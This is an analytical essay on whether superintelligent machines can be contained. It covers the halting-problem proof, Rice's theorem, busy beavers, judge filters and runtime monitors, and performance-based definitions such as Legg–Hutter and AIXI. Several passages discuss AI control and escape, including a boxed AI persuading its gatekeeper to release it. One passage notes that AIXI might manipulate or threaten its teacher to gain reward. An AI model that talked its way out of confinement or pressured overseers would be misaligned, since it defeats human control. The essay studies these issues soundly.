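Language models still need to execute steps reliably, because many problems require a long chain of exact steps. In *The Imitation Game* (2025), Hua, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to work more like a Turing machine. Their training examples listed every step in order, kept each step as small as possible, and copied each step's numbers next to where the model would use them. The examples covered 18 tasks, including sorting, addition and choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag.

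The researchers trained the model on short problems and tested it on longer ones. When adding large numbers, it was right 97 per cent of the time at the short lengths and 86.5 per cent at the longest. Models trained with two earlier methods scored 24 and 35 per cent at the longest. Across the 18 tasks, it also outperformed DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with almost a hundred times as many parameters. Adding more human-sounding commentary to the steps made little difference.

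So training a language model to work through problems step by step, somewhat as a Turing machine does, can improve its reasoning. But training on one task did little for other tasks, even those that use the same type of algorithm, and some commercial models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, could already solve these problems well without it. Hua and colleagues produced the training examples by writing a Python program for each task and recording its steps, so an ordinary computer could already solve every problem at any length its memory allowed.

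## Does the 2021 definition of a superintelligent machine fit any computer with sensors and actuators?

Universality explains little of what language models can do, but one well-known formal definition of superintelligence is based on it. Alfonseca and colleagues first circulated the definition in 2016 and published it in 2021, with a proof that no program can determine in every case whether such a machine will harm people. The proof is correct, but the definition also fits a phone and, with a change of program, the greenhouse controller, so the theorem applies to computers in general.

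### The definition, clause by clause

In the 2021 paper, a superintelligent machine is a programmable machine with a program, R. It receives an input, D, from the external world, described as "the state of the world", and can act on the world as a function of its program's output, R(D). R must also be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, which here means computing step by step what any other program would do.

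| Clause | Greenhouse controller | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Programmable | Yes | Yes |
| Receives the state of the world | One temperature a minute | Camera, microphone, location, the internet |
| Acts on the world | Heater and vent | Screen, speaker, messages, payments |
| Its program can simulate a universal machine | Only after a change of program | Yes, within its memory |

The last clause applies to the loaded program, so the controller fails it at first. A program that compares a temperature with 18 and 26 cannot imitate other machines. Its owner could easily change that by adding an interpreter, a program that reads another program and carries out its instructions. Simple interpreters fit in a few kilobytes. A phone already has one in its web browser, which runs the programs in web pages. Strictly speaking, both machines still fail the clause because their memory is finite, but so would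 a superintelligence built from real hardware.

Only the input clause could exclude these machines. Read literally, it excludes every machine, since no computer inside the world can store the state of the whole world. The clause must therefore refer to some part of that state, such as a temperature. Alfonseca and colleagues evidently have something richer in mind, because they write of "powerful sensors" and of arbitrarily complex input. But richness is a matter of degree. The owner could add a second thermometer, then a camera, then an internet connection without making the controller superintelligent, because it would only have more data to compare with 18 and 26.

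Unlike Bostrom's informal definition, the formal one doesn't require R to do anything well. According to Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Bostrom has argued that any superintelligence must be universal. But many unintelligent things are universal too. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, working under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine. Such a man also has eyes and hands, which serve as sensors and actuators, so he comes close to meeting their definition.

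### The proof

The paper defines a machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs two functions. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) calls Harm(R, D) and blocks the run if the result is TRUE, or allows it if the result is FALSE.

To show that nobody can write Harm, Alfonseca and colleagues construct a program called HaltHarm. It takes a Turing machine T and an input I, and does two things in order:

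1. It runs T on I.
2. It carries out HarmHumans, an operation that harms people and takes a finite time.

Running T harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm only if T halts on I, since otherwise it never reaches its second step. Suppose Harm were always right. Running it on HaltHarm with the input (T, I) would then return TRUE if T halts on I and FALSE if T runs for ever. Harm would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. This proves the paper's Theorem 1, that the harming problem is undecidable.

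In the greenhouse, HarmHumans could be an instruction to leave the heater on until the building catches fire. If T is INVERT, the fire is easy to predict. But T could also be a machine that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) report in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that such a machine needs only 25 states. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and was still open when they wrote, holds that no such number exists. Determining whether this controller, given unlimited memory, would ever start a fire would therefore settle the conjecture.

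Theorem 1 is about programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, the paper assumes (Assumption 2) that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, that D includes every input that such a machine can run, and that the language of R contains HarmHumans. From this it derives the corollary that the containment problem is incomputable.

The corollary rules out a single procedure that can judge every machine meeting the assumption, but a particular machine may still be easy to judge. HaltHarm simulates any machine and does harm when the simulation ends, whereas the assumption requires only that R can simulate any machine and that its language has an instruction for harm. For example, a phone app might run any program its user types in and show the result on the screen. The phone's programming language has instructions for making payments, but the app never uses them. If the harmful operation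 is a payment, Harm is easy to compute for this app, even though the app is universal, because the answer is always FALSE.

The proof does not depend on the machine's intelligence. Every line still holds if one replaces "superintelligent machine" with "phone". If one also replaces HarmHumans with "ring", the theorem becomes that no program can tell in every case whether a phone will ever ring. In the 1980s, Fred Cohen used a similar argument to show that no program can detect every computer virus, and *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) applied the halting problem to weapons. More recently, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* has argued that any AI system expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable ways. That paper treats such expressiveness as necessary but not sufficient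 for general intelligence, and phones have it too.

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes an argument that does depend on intelligence. He argues that a person who could predict every decision of a superintelligence could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. This argument does not apply to a phone. But safety may not require predicting every decision, since a beginner who cannot foresee a chess champion's moves can still predict who will win.

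### Rice's theorem and detecting superintelligence

HaltHarm is a special case of a theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what programs compute, meaning which outputs they give for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide in every case whether a given program has it.

The proof works like HaltHarm. Suppose the property is "outputs 7 for at least one input". For any T and I, we can write a program that ignores its own input, runs T on I, and then outputs 7. This program has the property only if T halts on I, so anyone who could always detect the property could solve the halting problem. The same method works for every property that Rice's theorem covers. Alfonseca and colleagues list several, such as whether a program accepts exactly one input, as a password checker should.

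The 2021 paper states Rice's theorem too broadly, as a claim about any non-trivial property of a Turing machine. Fox points out that having seven states is a non-trivial property, since some machines have it and others don't, yet one can decide it by counting the states. The theorem covers only semantic properties, which concern what a program computes, and not how the program is written or how fast it runs.

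Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that we may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived. They write that "displays superintelligence" is another non-trivial property and therefore undecidable. Fox replies that intelligence depends partly on speed. A chatbot that took a year over every answer would seem much less intelligent than one that gave the same answers at once, and a superintelligence would have to beat people at bullet chess, where players have only a minute or two for a whole game. Adding useless loops to a program slows it down without changing its answers. If the slow version doesn't count as intelligent and the fast one does, then intelligence depends on more than what a program computes, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Fox concludes that the question is still open.

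A speed requirement doesn't make a perfect detector possible, although Fox is right about Rice's theorem. Given a fast superintelligent program S, we can write a new program that, when it receives a question n letters long, first runs T on I for n steps. It answers "banana" if T has halted by then, and otherwise passes the question to S. The new program is only a little slower than S. If T never halts, the new program answers every question as well as S does. If T halts after a million steps, the new program answers "banana" to every question of a million letters or more. A perfect detector could tell these cases apart, so it would again solve the halting problem.

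The construction depends on questions of unlimited length. If a definition covers only questions up to some fixed length, answered within a fixed time, a tester could in principle ask them all, though in practice a good sample would be convincing enough.

Fox raises a similar objection about containment. A contained machine should not even write a secret in its working memory and then erase it, and this too concerns how a program runs. But the proof of Theorem 1 doesn't use Rice's theorem. A program that does a harmless calculation and then publishes a secret is contained only if the calculation never ends, so deciding containment under Fox's stricter definition would still require solving the halting problem.

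### The same is true of phones

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that ordinary computers can't be guaranteed safe either. They write that billions of programs run on connected machines, and that nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain reaction that transmits missile launch codes and starts a nuclear war. People still use their phones every day, confident "for all practical purposes" that they are not in one of the troublesome cases.

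The paper gives several reasons to doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Programs that learn can change their behaviour, so it is harder to assume anything about what they will eventually do. A superintelligence would also be far more complex than the tiny machines that people already cannot analyse. Its task would be open-ended too. Formal verification, which mathematically proves that a program meets its specification, works for restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. People would want a superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and according to the paper, such problems don't allow those restrictions.

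The theorem doesn't depend on any of these worries, which are reasonable but also apply to phones to some degree. A phone runs millions of lines of code, receives unpredictable input from the internet, and carries apps that learn from their users. Alfonseca and colleagues say that computability theory cannot settle whether practical safety would carry over. In practice, they write, the best case is an error rate that can be made as small as one likes but never zero. People already accept a small error rate for aircraft. Whether they should accept one for a superintelligence depends on how much damage a single error could do, which the theorem doesn't address.

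### Checking one program at a time

Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that the theorem rules out a procedure for judging *arbitrary* programs, whereas engineers want to judge particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Yampolskiy also writes that the result holds "only for arbitrary programs", though he thinks advanced AI cannot be fully controlled and so has no reason to play the result down.

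Alfonseca and colleagues claim that any solution to the harming problem must simulate the program it judges, but for a particular program this is often unnecessary. The greenhouse controller sets its heater again after every reading, so as long as the chip works properly, the heater is on only if the latest reading was below 18. We can know this without simulating the program.

The 2021 paper anticipates part of this reply, so it assumes that a superintelligence can run any program. CSER answers that designers could build a superintelligence that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with a pencil could also carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing what to work out.

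That answer is less persuasive now than it was in 2021, because AI agents built on language models routinely write and run programs, often without anyone reading the code first. Even so, the programs an agent writes to do its job are far from a random selection of all possible programs. And as in the phone app example, a system can run any program safely if those programs have no access to the harmful operation.

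A more serious difficulty is that nobody writes a neural network line by line. Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that if we were given a highly intelligent machine and had to find a way to control it, "we would be toast". Russell adds that, fortunately, people decide what to build. Fox replies that today's networks are so hard to understand that they might as well have come from outer space. A trained network is a particular program, so the theorem doesn't rule out checking it, but its designers didn't design it to be checked. CSER accepts that complex programs may have consequences nobody foresees, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

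### What happened to the busy beavers

Alfonseca and colleagues used the busy beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó invented in 1962, to convey how hard it is to inspect programs. The game starts every Turing machine with n states and two symbols on a blank tape. Some never halt. Of those that do, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most marks on its tape. A related quantity, S(n), is the number of steps in the longest run among the machines that halt.

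No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, it would solve the halting problem for blank tapes, because any n-state machine still running after S(n) steps will never halt. For one to four states, the values of S are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

When the 2021 paper appeared, the five-state case was still unsolved. A machine discovered in 1989 halted after 47,176,870 steps and left 4,098 marks, but about 40 other machines behaved irregularly and nobody had proved that they never halt. In 1990 the researcher Allen Brady had predicted that nobody would ever prove that those two numbers were the maximums.

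Blanchard and colleagues have now proved it. They belong to an online collaboration in which most contributors have no academic post, and one member released the finished proof in 2024. Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof, confirms that theirs establishes whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. General methods handled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 enters a loop only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps, so simulation alone would never have revealed that it doesn't halt.

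Most of the general methods resemble the argument about the heater. The researchers look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one but no halting one, and that the machine can never leave. If they find such a set, they have proved that the machine runs for ever and don't need to follow the whole run.

The six-state case is much further from a solution. The record in the 2021 paper was a run of more than 10^36,534 steps. By Blanchard and colleagues' figures, the current record is longer than a tower of powers of two (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height is a tower of 65,536 twos. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reports that such numbers are physically impossible to write out in standard notation. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists the case as unsolved and explains that a solution would have to settle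 whether a machine called Antihydra ever halts. That depends on a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously difficult question about repeatedly halving and tripling whole numbers.

These results support both sides. People have worked out whether some particular machines halt after the problem once looked hopeless, but for some larger machines the question is as hard as deep questions in mathematics. A 744-state machine halts if the Riemann hypothesis is false and runs for ever if it is true, so answering either question answers the other. A 748-state machine halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, it runs for ever, but nobody can prove this from those axioms.

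CSER wrote that creating a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. The 748-state machine fits this claim, because people designed it to be unpredictable. Antihydra is at least a reason to be cautious about the claim, since nobody designed it to be difficult. Researchers found it by searching through small machines, and training a neural network is also a kind of search.

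Alfonseca and colleagues infer that a superintelligence with an arbitrarily large number of states would be harder to inspect than a busy beaver. They may be right, but the number of states is a poor guide to how hard a machine is to inspect. A machine with a million states that moves right at every step and stops at the first blank is easy to understand, while Antihydra is hard to understand even though it has only six states.

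### Machines that always halt

Some researchers have tried to design machines that avoid the halting problem. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations on each input and then stops. If its input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and one could in principle check the output for each.

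This method is practical for the greenhouse controller. If the thermometer gives a 10-bit reading, there are 1,024 cases, and a laptop could check them all in less than a second. For a language model, the cases are all the possible contents of its context window. The question becomes decidable, as Melo and colleagues say, but no computer could ever finish checking all those cases.

They therefore recommend a filter. A second program, the judge, checks each output as the network produces it, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless default. Nobody needs to check all the inputs in advance. The hard part is writing a judge that recognises harm. Alfonseca and colleagues avoided that difficulty by assuming that a program could contain an exact definition of harm.

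An earlier version of the work, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), also explains how easily the guarantee is lost. A language model always finishes computing its next token, but an agent runs the model repeatedly, and that loop need not end. The judge also examines one output at a time, so it could approve a series of steps that are harmless separately but harmful together. A counter that shuts the agent down after a fixed number of steps restores the guarantee of halting. But a machine can do harm before it halts, and Melo and colleagues stress that the answer to a decidable question may still be unfavourable.

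Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that this approach checks one finite configuration at a time. No algorithm can certify safety across finite configurations of every size. Any run that ends in harm uses finite time and memory, so checking every size would again amount to solving the halting problem. Nor can any algorithm always tell whether a safe system will stay safe after it rewrites its own program. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

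This conclusion goes too far if it means that no self-modifying system can be safe. The theorems again concern a procedure that must work for every system and every modification. A designer could allow only modifications that come with a proof of safety, though this would mean rejecting some good ones. Gumbau Mezquita fairly describes such measures as sacrifices, but many designers would gladly make them. Phones that install updates automatically already raise the same problem.

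### Removing the harmful operation

All these results are about predicting harm, but it is possible to prevent harm without predicting it. The 2021 definition requires a control strategy to allow every harmless run, so a guard that sometimes blocks harmless programs doesn't qualify, although it may be what an engineer wants. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), which reuses the HaltHarm construction, also discusses monitors that watch a program while it runs. A monitor doesn't need to predict whether the program will ever attempt a forbidden action, as long as it can intervene when the program does.

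The greenhouse owner could do this with an old-fashioned thermostat. Its metal strip, wired into the heater's circuit, would bend and cut the power at 40 degrees, whatever the chip was doing. HaltHarm could then run on the controller and T could halt without causing a fire, and the owner wouldn't need to know anything about Goldbach's conjecture. Theorem 1 assumes that the machine has a harmful operation, and it doesn't rule out a useful machine that has none.

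This works well for the controller because it has one dangerous actuator. It is much harder for a phone, which can send messages, move money and give instructions to other machines, and any of these actions might be a first step towards harm. Cutting off all communication would be safe, but Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people would then lose the benefits they built the machine to provide.

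Even a text channel may give a machine too much influence over the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, ran experiments in which he played an AI confined to a computer and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to let him out, using only typed conversation. Fox reports that Yudkowsky succeeded in three of five attempts. Five games between human players are weak evidence about machines, but they show that words on a screen can work as an actuator. A sufficiently persuasive machine might talk the owner into removing a metal strip, even though no argument can stop the strip from bending.

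## Do definitions based on performance separate superintelligence from a computer?

The 2021 definition fits a phone because it doesn't require the machine to do anything well. Definitions based on performance separate a superintelligence from an ordinary computer, because a computer achieves nothing until somebody loads a program, and most programs do only one job. But these definitions mostly don't specify what the machine would try to do or how much of the world it could affect.

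### The Legg–Hutter score

The most general of these definitions comes from two AI researchers, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn that phrase into a formula. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In the greenhouse, the observation might be "17 degrees", the action "heater on", and the reward a figure for the health of the tomatoes. The agent's score is

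Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the odds of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the odds of each possible observation and reward after any history.
- E is the set of all environments whose odds a program can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
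- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to earn in μ.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen universal Turing machine, the "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ, which halves with each extra bit.
- Υ(π) is the score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58.

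Suppose only three environments existed, whose shortest programs were 1, 2 and 3 bits long. (Real programs would be far longer.) The greenhouse controller's fixed program does well in the greenhouse and earns nothing in the other two. A program that learns by trial and error does slightly worse in the greenhouse, because it spends time experimenting, but it does equally well in all three.

| Environment | Weight | Fixed program earns | Learner earns |
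|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Maze | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Card game | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| **Score** | | **0.45** | **0.70** |

Both programs could run on the same chip. Legg and Hutter describe a simple learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. It takes the action that looks best nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. With a few dozen possible observations, the table would fit in 20 kilobytes. If the owner replaces the old program with the learner, the score rises from 0.45 to 0.70 on the same hardware. The score is therefore a property of the program, and a computer without a program has no score.

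IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores lower than this simple learner because it gets almost no reward outside chess. Better agents remember more and look further ahead. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a large one. Climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for both turns, but an agent that considers only the next reward never plans to climb.

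None of these agents has to be universal. The formula uses a universal machine only to define K, which measures how complicated each environment is. Legg and Hutter also deliberately left computing time out of the formula, arguing that a rat with human problem-solving abilities would not count as more intelligent than a person merely because its brain was smaller.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

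Hutter had already defined the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its definition in a single line, which amounts to four steps:

1. Consider every program that could be producing the observations and rewards, and give a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ).
2. Discard every program that contradicts the history so far.
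3. For each possible action, work out the total future reward to expect, averaging over the remaining programs by weight and assuming the best choice at every later turn.
4. Take the action with the highest expected total.

For example, suppose two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 4/5. Suppose also that going left gives a reward of 1 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer one, and going right does the opposite. The expected reward is then 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, so AIXI goes left.

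No computer can carry out these steps. A candidate program that has produced nothing so far might be about to produce the right observation or might run forever, and telling these cases apart would require solving the halting problem. Hutter calls AIXI "limit-computable", meaning that a computer could keep revising its output until it settled on AIXI's next action, but could never determine that it had settled.

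A computable version, AIXItl, is limited to programs up to l bits long that take at most t steps per turn. There are roughly 2^l of them, so each turn takes about t × 2^l steps. Even the number that encodes INVERT, the tiny machine that swaps 0s and 1s, is 102 bits long, and a supercomputer doing 10^18 operations a second would need about 160,000 years per turn to spend one operation on each program of that length. Hutter describes AIXItl as provably optimal but still intractable.

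Cruder approximations do work. MC-AIXI-CTW, for example, samples possible futures instead of considering them all, and chooses from a much smaller range of predictors. Hutter reports that it learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict internet text can be seen as another approximation to the same ideal, though they add that this theory has not been the main force behind modern AI.

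An agent can also have the highest average performance over all computable environments and still fail in this one. AIXI starts with no knowledge of the world, and Hutter expects that a robot with an AIXI brain would run out of battery unless a teacher guided it at first. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that nobody would want to ride in a car that AIXI was driving, even though Google's driving software would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

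### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine it is written for. This hardly matters for prediction, because any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other. Changing the reference machine therefore adds at most the interpreter's length to each program, and a system that only predicts a sequence makes at most a fixed number of extra mistakes.

The choice of reference machine matters much more for agents that act. In the example above, suppose a different reference machine needs 5 bits for the maze and 6 for the card game, instead of 2 and 3. The weights become 1/2, 1/32 and 1/64. The fixed program still scores 0.45, but the learner's score falls to 0.44, so their ranking reverses even though neither program has changed.

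Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this effect has no limit. In their example environment, the agent's first action determines whether it receives full reward for ever or nothing for ever. On some reference machines, this environment has 99.9 per cent of the total weight, so an agent scores above 0.999 if it chooses the right first action and below 0.001 otherwise. With a suitable machine, the policy "do nothing" scores arbitrarily close to the maximum, while AIXI scores arbitrarily close to zero.

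AIXI also takes its starting beliefs from a reference machine. Leike and Hutter construct one that makes AIXI almost certain that leaving a particular routine will end all reward forever. As long as the routine earns a little reward, AIXI keeps to it and never finds out that the belief is false. With some routines, it would predict only a third of binary digits correctly, worse than tossing a coin.

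Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". Legg and Hutter had admitted in 2007 that rankings could change with the reference machine, but expected the effect to be small for simple machines and capable agents. Nobody has found a good rule for excluding the machines in the 2015 proofs, though they are certainly contrived and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. Requiring that a reference machine and an ordinary one have short interpreters for each other doesn't help, because one of these dogmatic machines needs only about ten extra bits to run any program written for an ordinary one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects the preference for simplicity as a basis for the weights, though it supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments.

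The result weakens the score as an exact measure more than it weakens the idea behind it. If one program earns more than another in every environment on a list, it scores higher whatever the weights are. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can beat another in this way across all computable environments, because for any two agents that behave differently, some environment gives a high reward to the first and a low reward to the second. But one agent can easily beat another on every task in a list that people care about, so a usable definition has to specify which tasks count.

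### Can software perform well by itself?

Bennett (2023) argues in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* that Leike and Hutter's result points to a much wider problem. Whether software f1 succeeds depends on the hardware f2 that interprets it and the world f3 in which it acts, written f3(f2(f1)), so a claim about the performance of f1 alone is subjective. Bennett calls the mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes, who held that an immaterial mind moves the body through the pineal gland.

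The greenhouse example shows what is right about this. If an electrician swaps two wires, the instruction "heater on" opens the vent. The program is unchanged, but it now cools the tomatoes on cold nights, and its reward drops sharply.

However, people can still compare two programs fairly by keeping the hardware and the world the same. The scores of 0.45 and 0.70 came from the same chip with the same wiring, so the difference must come from the software. Software also depends less on particular hardware than Bennett's formula suggests, since any sufficiently powerful computer can run the same program. If the owner knows the wires are swapped, a short extra program can swap the signals back. The learner would probably detect the change by itself after a few cold nights, which the fixed program could not do.

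The link to Leike and Hutter is also weaker than it looks. In their proofs, the reference machine sets the weight of each environment and AIXI's starting beliefs. Changing the machine changes how much each environment counts, but a finished program still takes the same actions and earns the same reward in each one. Bennett admits to "significant abuse of notation" in comparing the two.

Bennett concludes that artificial general intelligence will be safer and more limited than theorists have supposed, because every physical system is finite and so falls short of the theoretical maximum. But human brains are finite too, so a machine could fall far short of that maximum and still outperform everyone alive.

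### Learning efficiency instead of performance

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to measuring performance alone, because a developer can get a system to any level of skill at a task by building in enough knowledge or giving it enough practice. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new situations differ from that experience.

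Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and both learn to win a new card game nine times out of ten. One needs 20 games of practice and the other 20,000. Their skill is equal, but by Chollet's definition the system that needed 20 games is far more intelligent.

Chollet's formal model distinguishes an intelligent system from the "skill programs" it produces. During training, the system writes a skill program that responds to a situation, then uses the resulting score and feedback to write a better one. After training, the final skill program responds to new situations without further help. In the greenhouse, the temperature program is a skill program, and the intelligent system is the person who wrote it. The controller's Legg–Hutter score was 0.45, but by Chollet's definition it has no intelligence, however well it performs, because it never acquires a skill.

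The task, the intelligent system and the skill programs all run on the same fixed universal Turing machine, so here too universality cannot explain why one system is more intelligent than another.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence is specialised, not general. They report an objection from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who say that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a good reply, because the greenhouse controller would also be general in Hassabis and Musk's sense if it had unlimited memory and a suitable learning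 program.

Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale and argues that researchers should measure AI against human abilities on tasks that matter to people. His tests, the ARC-AGI puzzles, are meant to be easy for humans and hard to solve by memorising. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such tests may measure a talent for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

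Learning efficiency has another drawback as a measure of danger. A system might store details of thousands of unpatched flaws in banking software but be unable to learn anything new. It would rate very low by Chollet's definition, yet a malicious user could do great damage with it.

### Outperforming tens of thousands of experts

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the Legg–Hutter score as background but define superintelligence by comparison with groups of human experts. On virtually all tasks, a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it would take a tenth of the time or less. If the group had 20,000 members, the system would have to do better in one year than the experts could with 200,000 years of combined work.

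The imagined experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without this condition, they could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, so no system could outperform them.

An ordinary computer already passes this test on some tasks. If 20,000 people each did one multiplication a minute for ten working years, they would complete about 24 billion, which a laptop can do in seconds. But with only a calculator program, the laptop could not design a vaccine or run a company. The requirement to succeed at virtually all tasks is therefore what separates a superintelligence from the laptop.

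The time limit also makes hardware part of the definition. If the greenhouse controller had unlimited memory and ran a superintelligent program, its Legg–Hutter score would be as high as a supercomputer's, because in that framework the environment waits for each action. But it would fail Genewein and colleagues' standard, because people would finish the work first.

Nobody can carry out this comparison as described, because it would take ten years and tens of thousands of experts willing to ignore everything invented since 2010. It is useful mainly to indicate scale. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent only if a large group of people could add nothing to its performance. They decided against this, partly because the system would still need people to direct it towards results those people found worthwhile.

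### Definitions in proposed laws

Legislators need a definition that a court could apply. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or that someone could easily modify to have, three characteristics together:

- It can enable a device or software to operate autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
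- It can enable a device or software to match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially enable a device or software to change or improve its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

The bill applies the definition to artificial intelligence, and it defines an AI system as a particular model, program or tool. On the natural reading, replacing one program with another doesn't count as modifying the first. The words "easily modified" on that reading don't make every large enough universal computer qualify, even though a superintelligent program, if one existed, would be easy to copy onto it.

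The bill's main duties apply to developers of any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations, whether or not the system meets the definition of superintelligence. At a million operations a second, the greenhouse controller would need about three trillion years to reach that threshold. A federal testing programme would assess, among other things, whether systems above the threshold could become superintelligent.

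A later bill would ban superintelligence. According to its sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system would qualify if it matched or exceeded human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It would also qualify if it could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the first condition as exceeding human ability, but under the sponsors' summary a system need only match it. That is a much lower standard, and far below the one that Genewein and colleagues set. Cappelletti reports that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

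### Goals and access to the world

All these definitions require a system to meet a standard of success across many tasks, which a bare computer does not. They differ in how they treat the system's goals and its access to the world.

| Definition | Standard of success | Goals | Access to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Expected reward across all computable environments | Whatever earns reward | Varies with the environment |
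| Chollet | Efficient learning of new skills | High scores on the given tasks | Varies with the task |
| Genewein and colleagues | Outperforming tens of thousands of experts on virtually all tasks | Not specified | Left out of the discussion |
| U.S. Senate bill of 2025 | Matching people across most tasks | "Broad objectives", not named | Enough to operate autonomously |
| Sanders and Casar | Matching people across a broad range of tasks, or being able to disempower humanity | Not specified | Needed only for the second alternative |

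An agent with a high Legg–Hutter score pursues whatever the reward signal favours. If the greenhouse owner rewarded dead tomatoes, it would kill them as skilfully as it would have grown them. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, notes that the score treats intelligence as separate from goals. The signal may also fail to produce what its designer wanted. Hutter notes that AIXI might, for example, manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. Chollet assumes that the system aims for high scores and doesn't try to explain why.

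A system's access to the world can vary just as much. The same learner, with the same score, could control one heater or every power station in a country. Genewein and colleagues write that an AI's interfaces with the world "will also matter greatly", but leave them out of scope. The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar comes closest to including access, because a system could *execute* a plan to disempower humanity only if its outputs reached enough people, money or machines.

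## Why can a computer not simply search for a superintelligent program?

Searching for a superintelligent program by trying every possible program would take far longer than the age of the universe, unless the program is very short. A program is a text, and a computer can write out every possible text in order of length, so it would eventually write out a superintelligent program if one exists. Evolution and machine learning have found capable systems much faster by skipping nearly all the possibilities.

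### The Library of Turing

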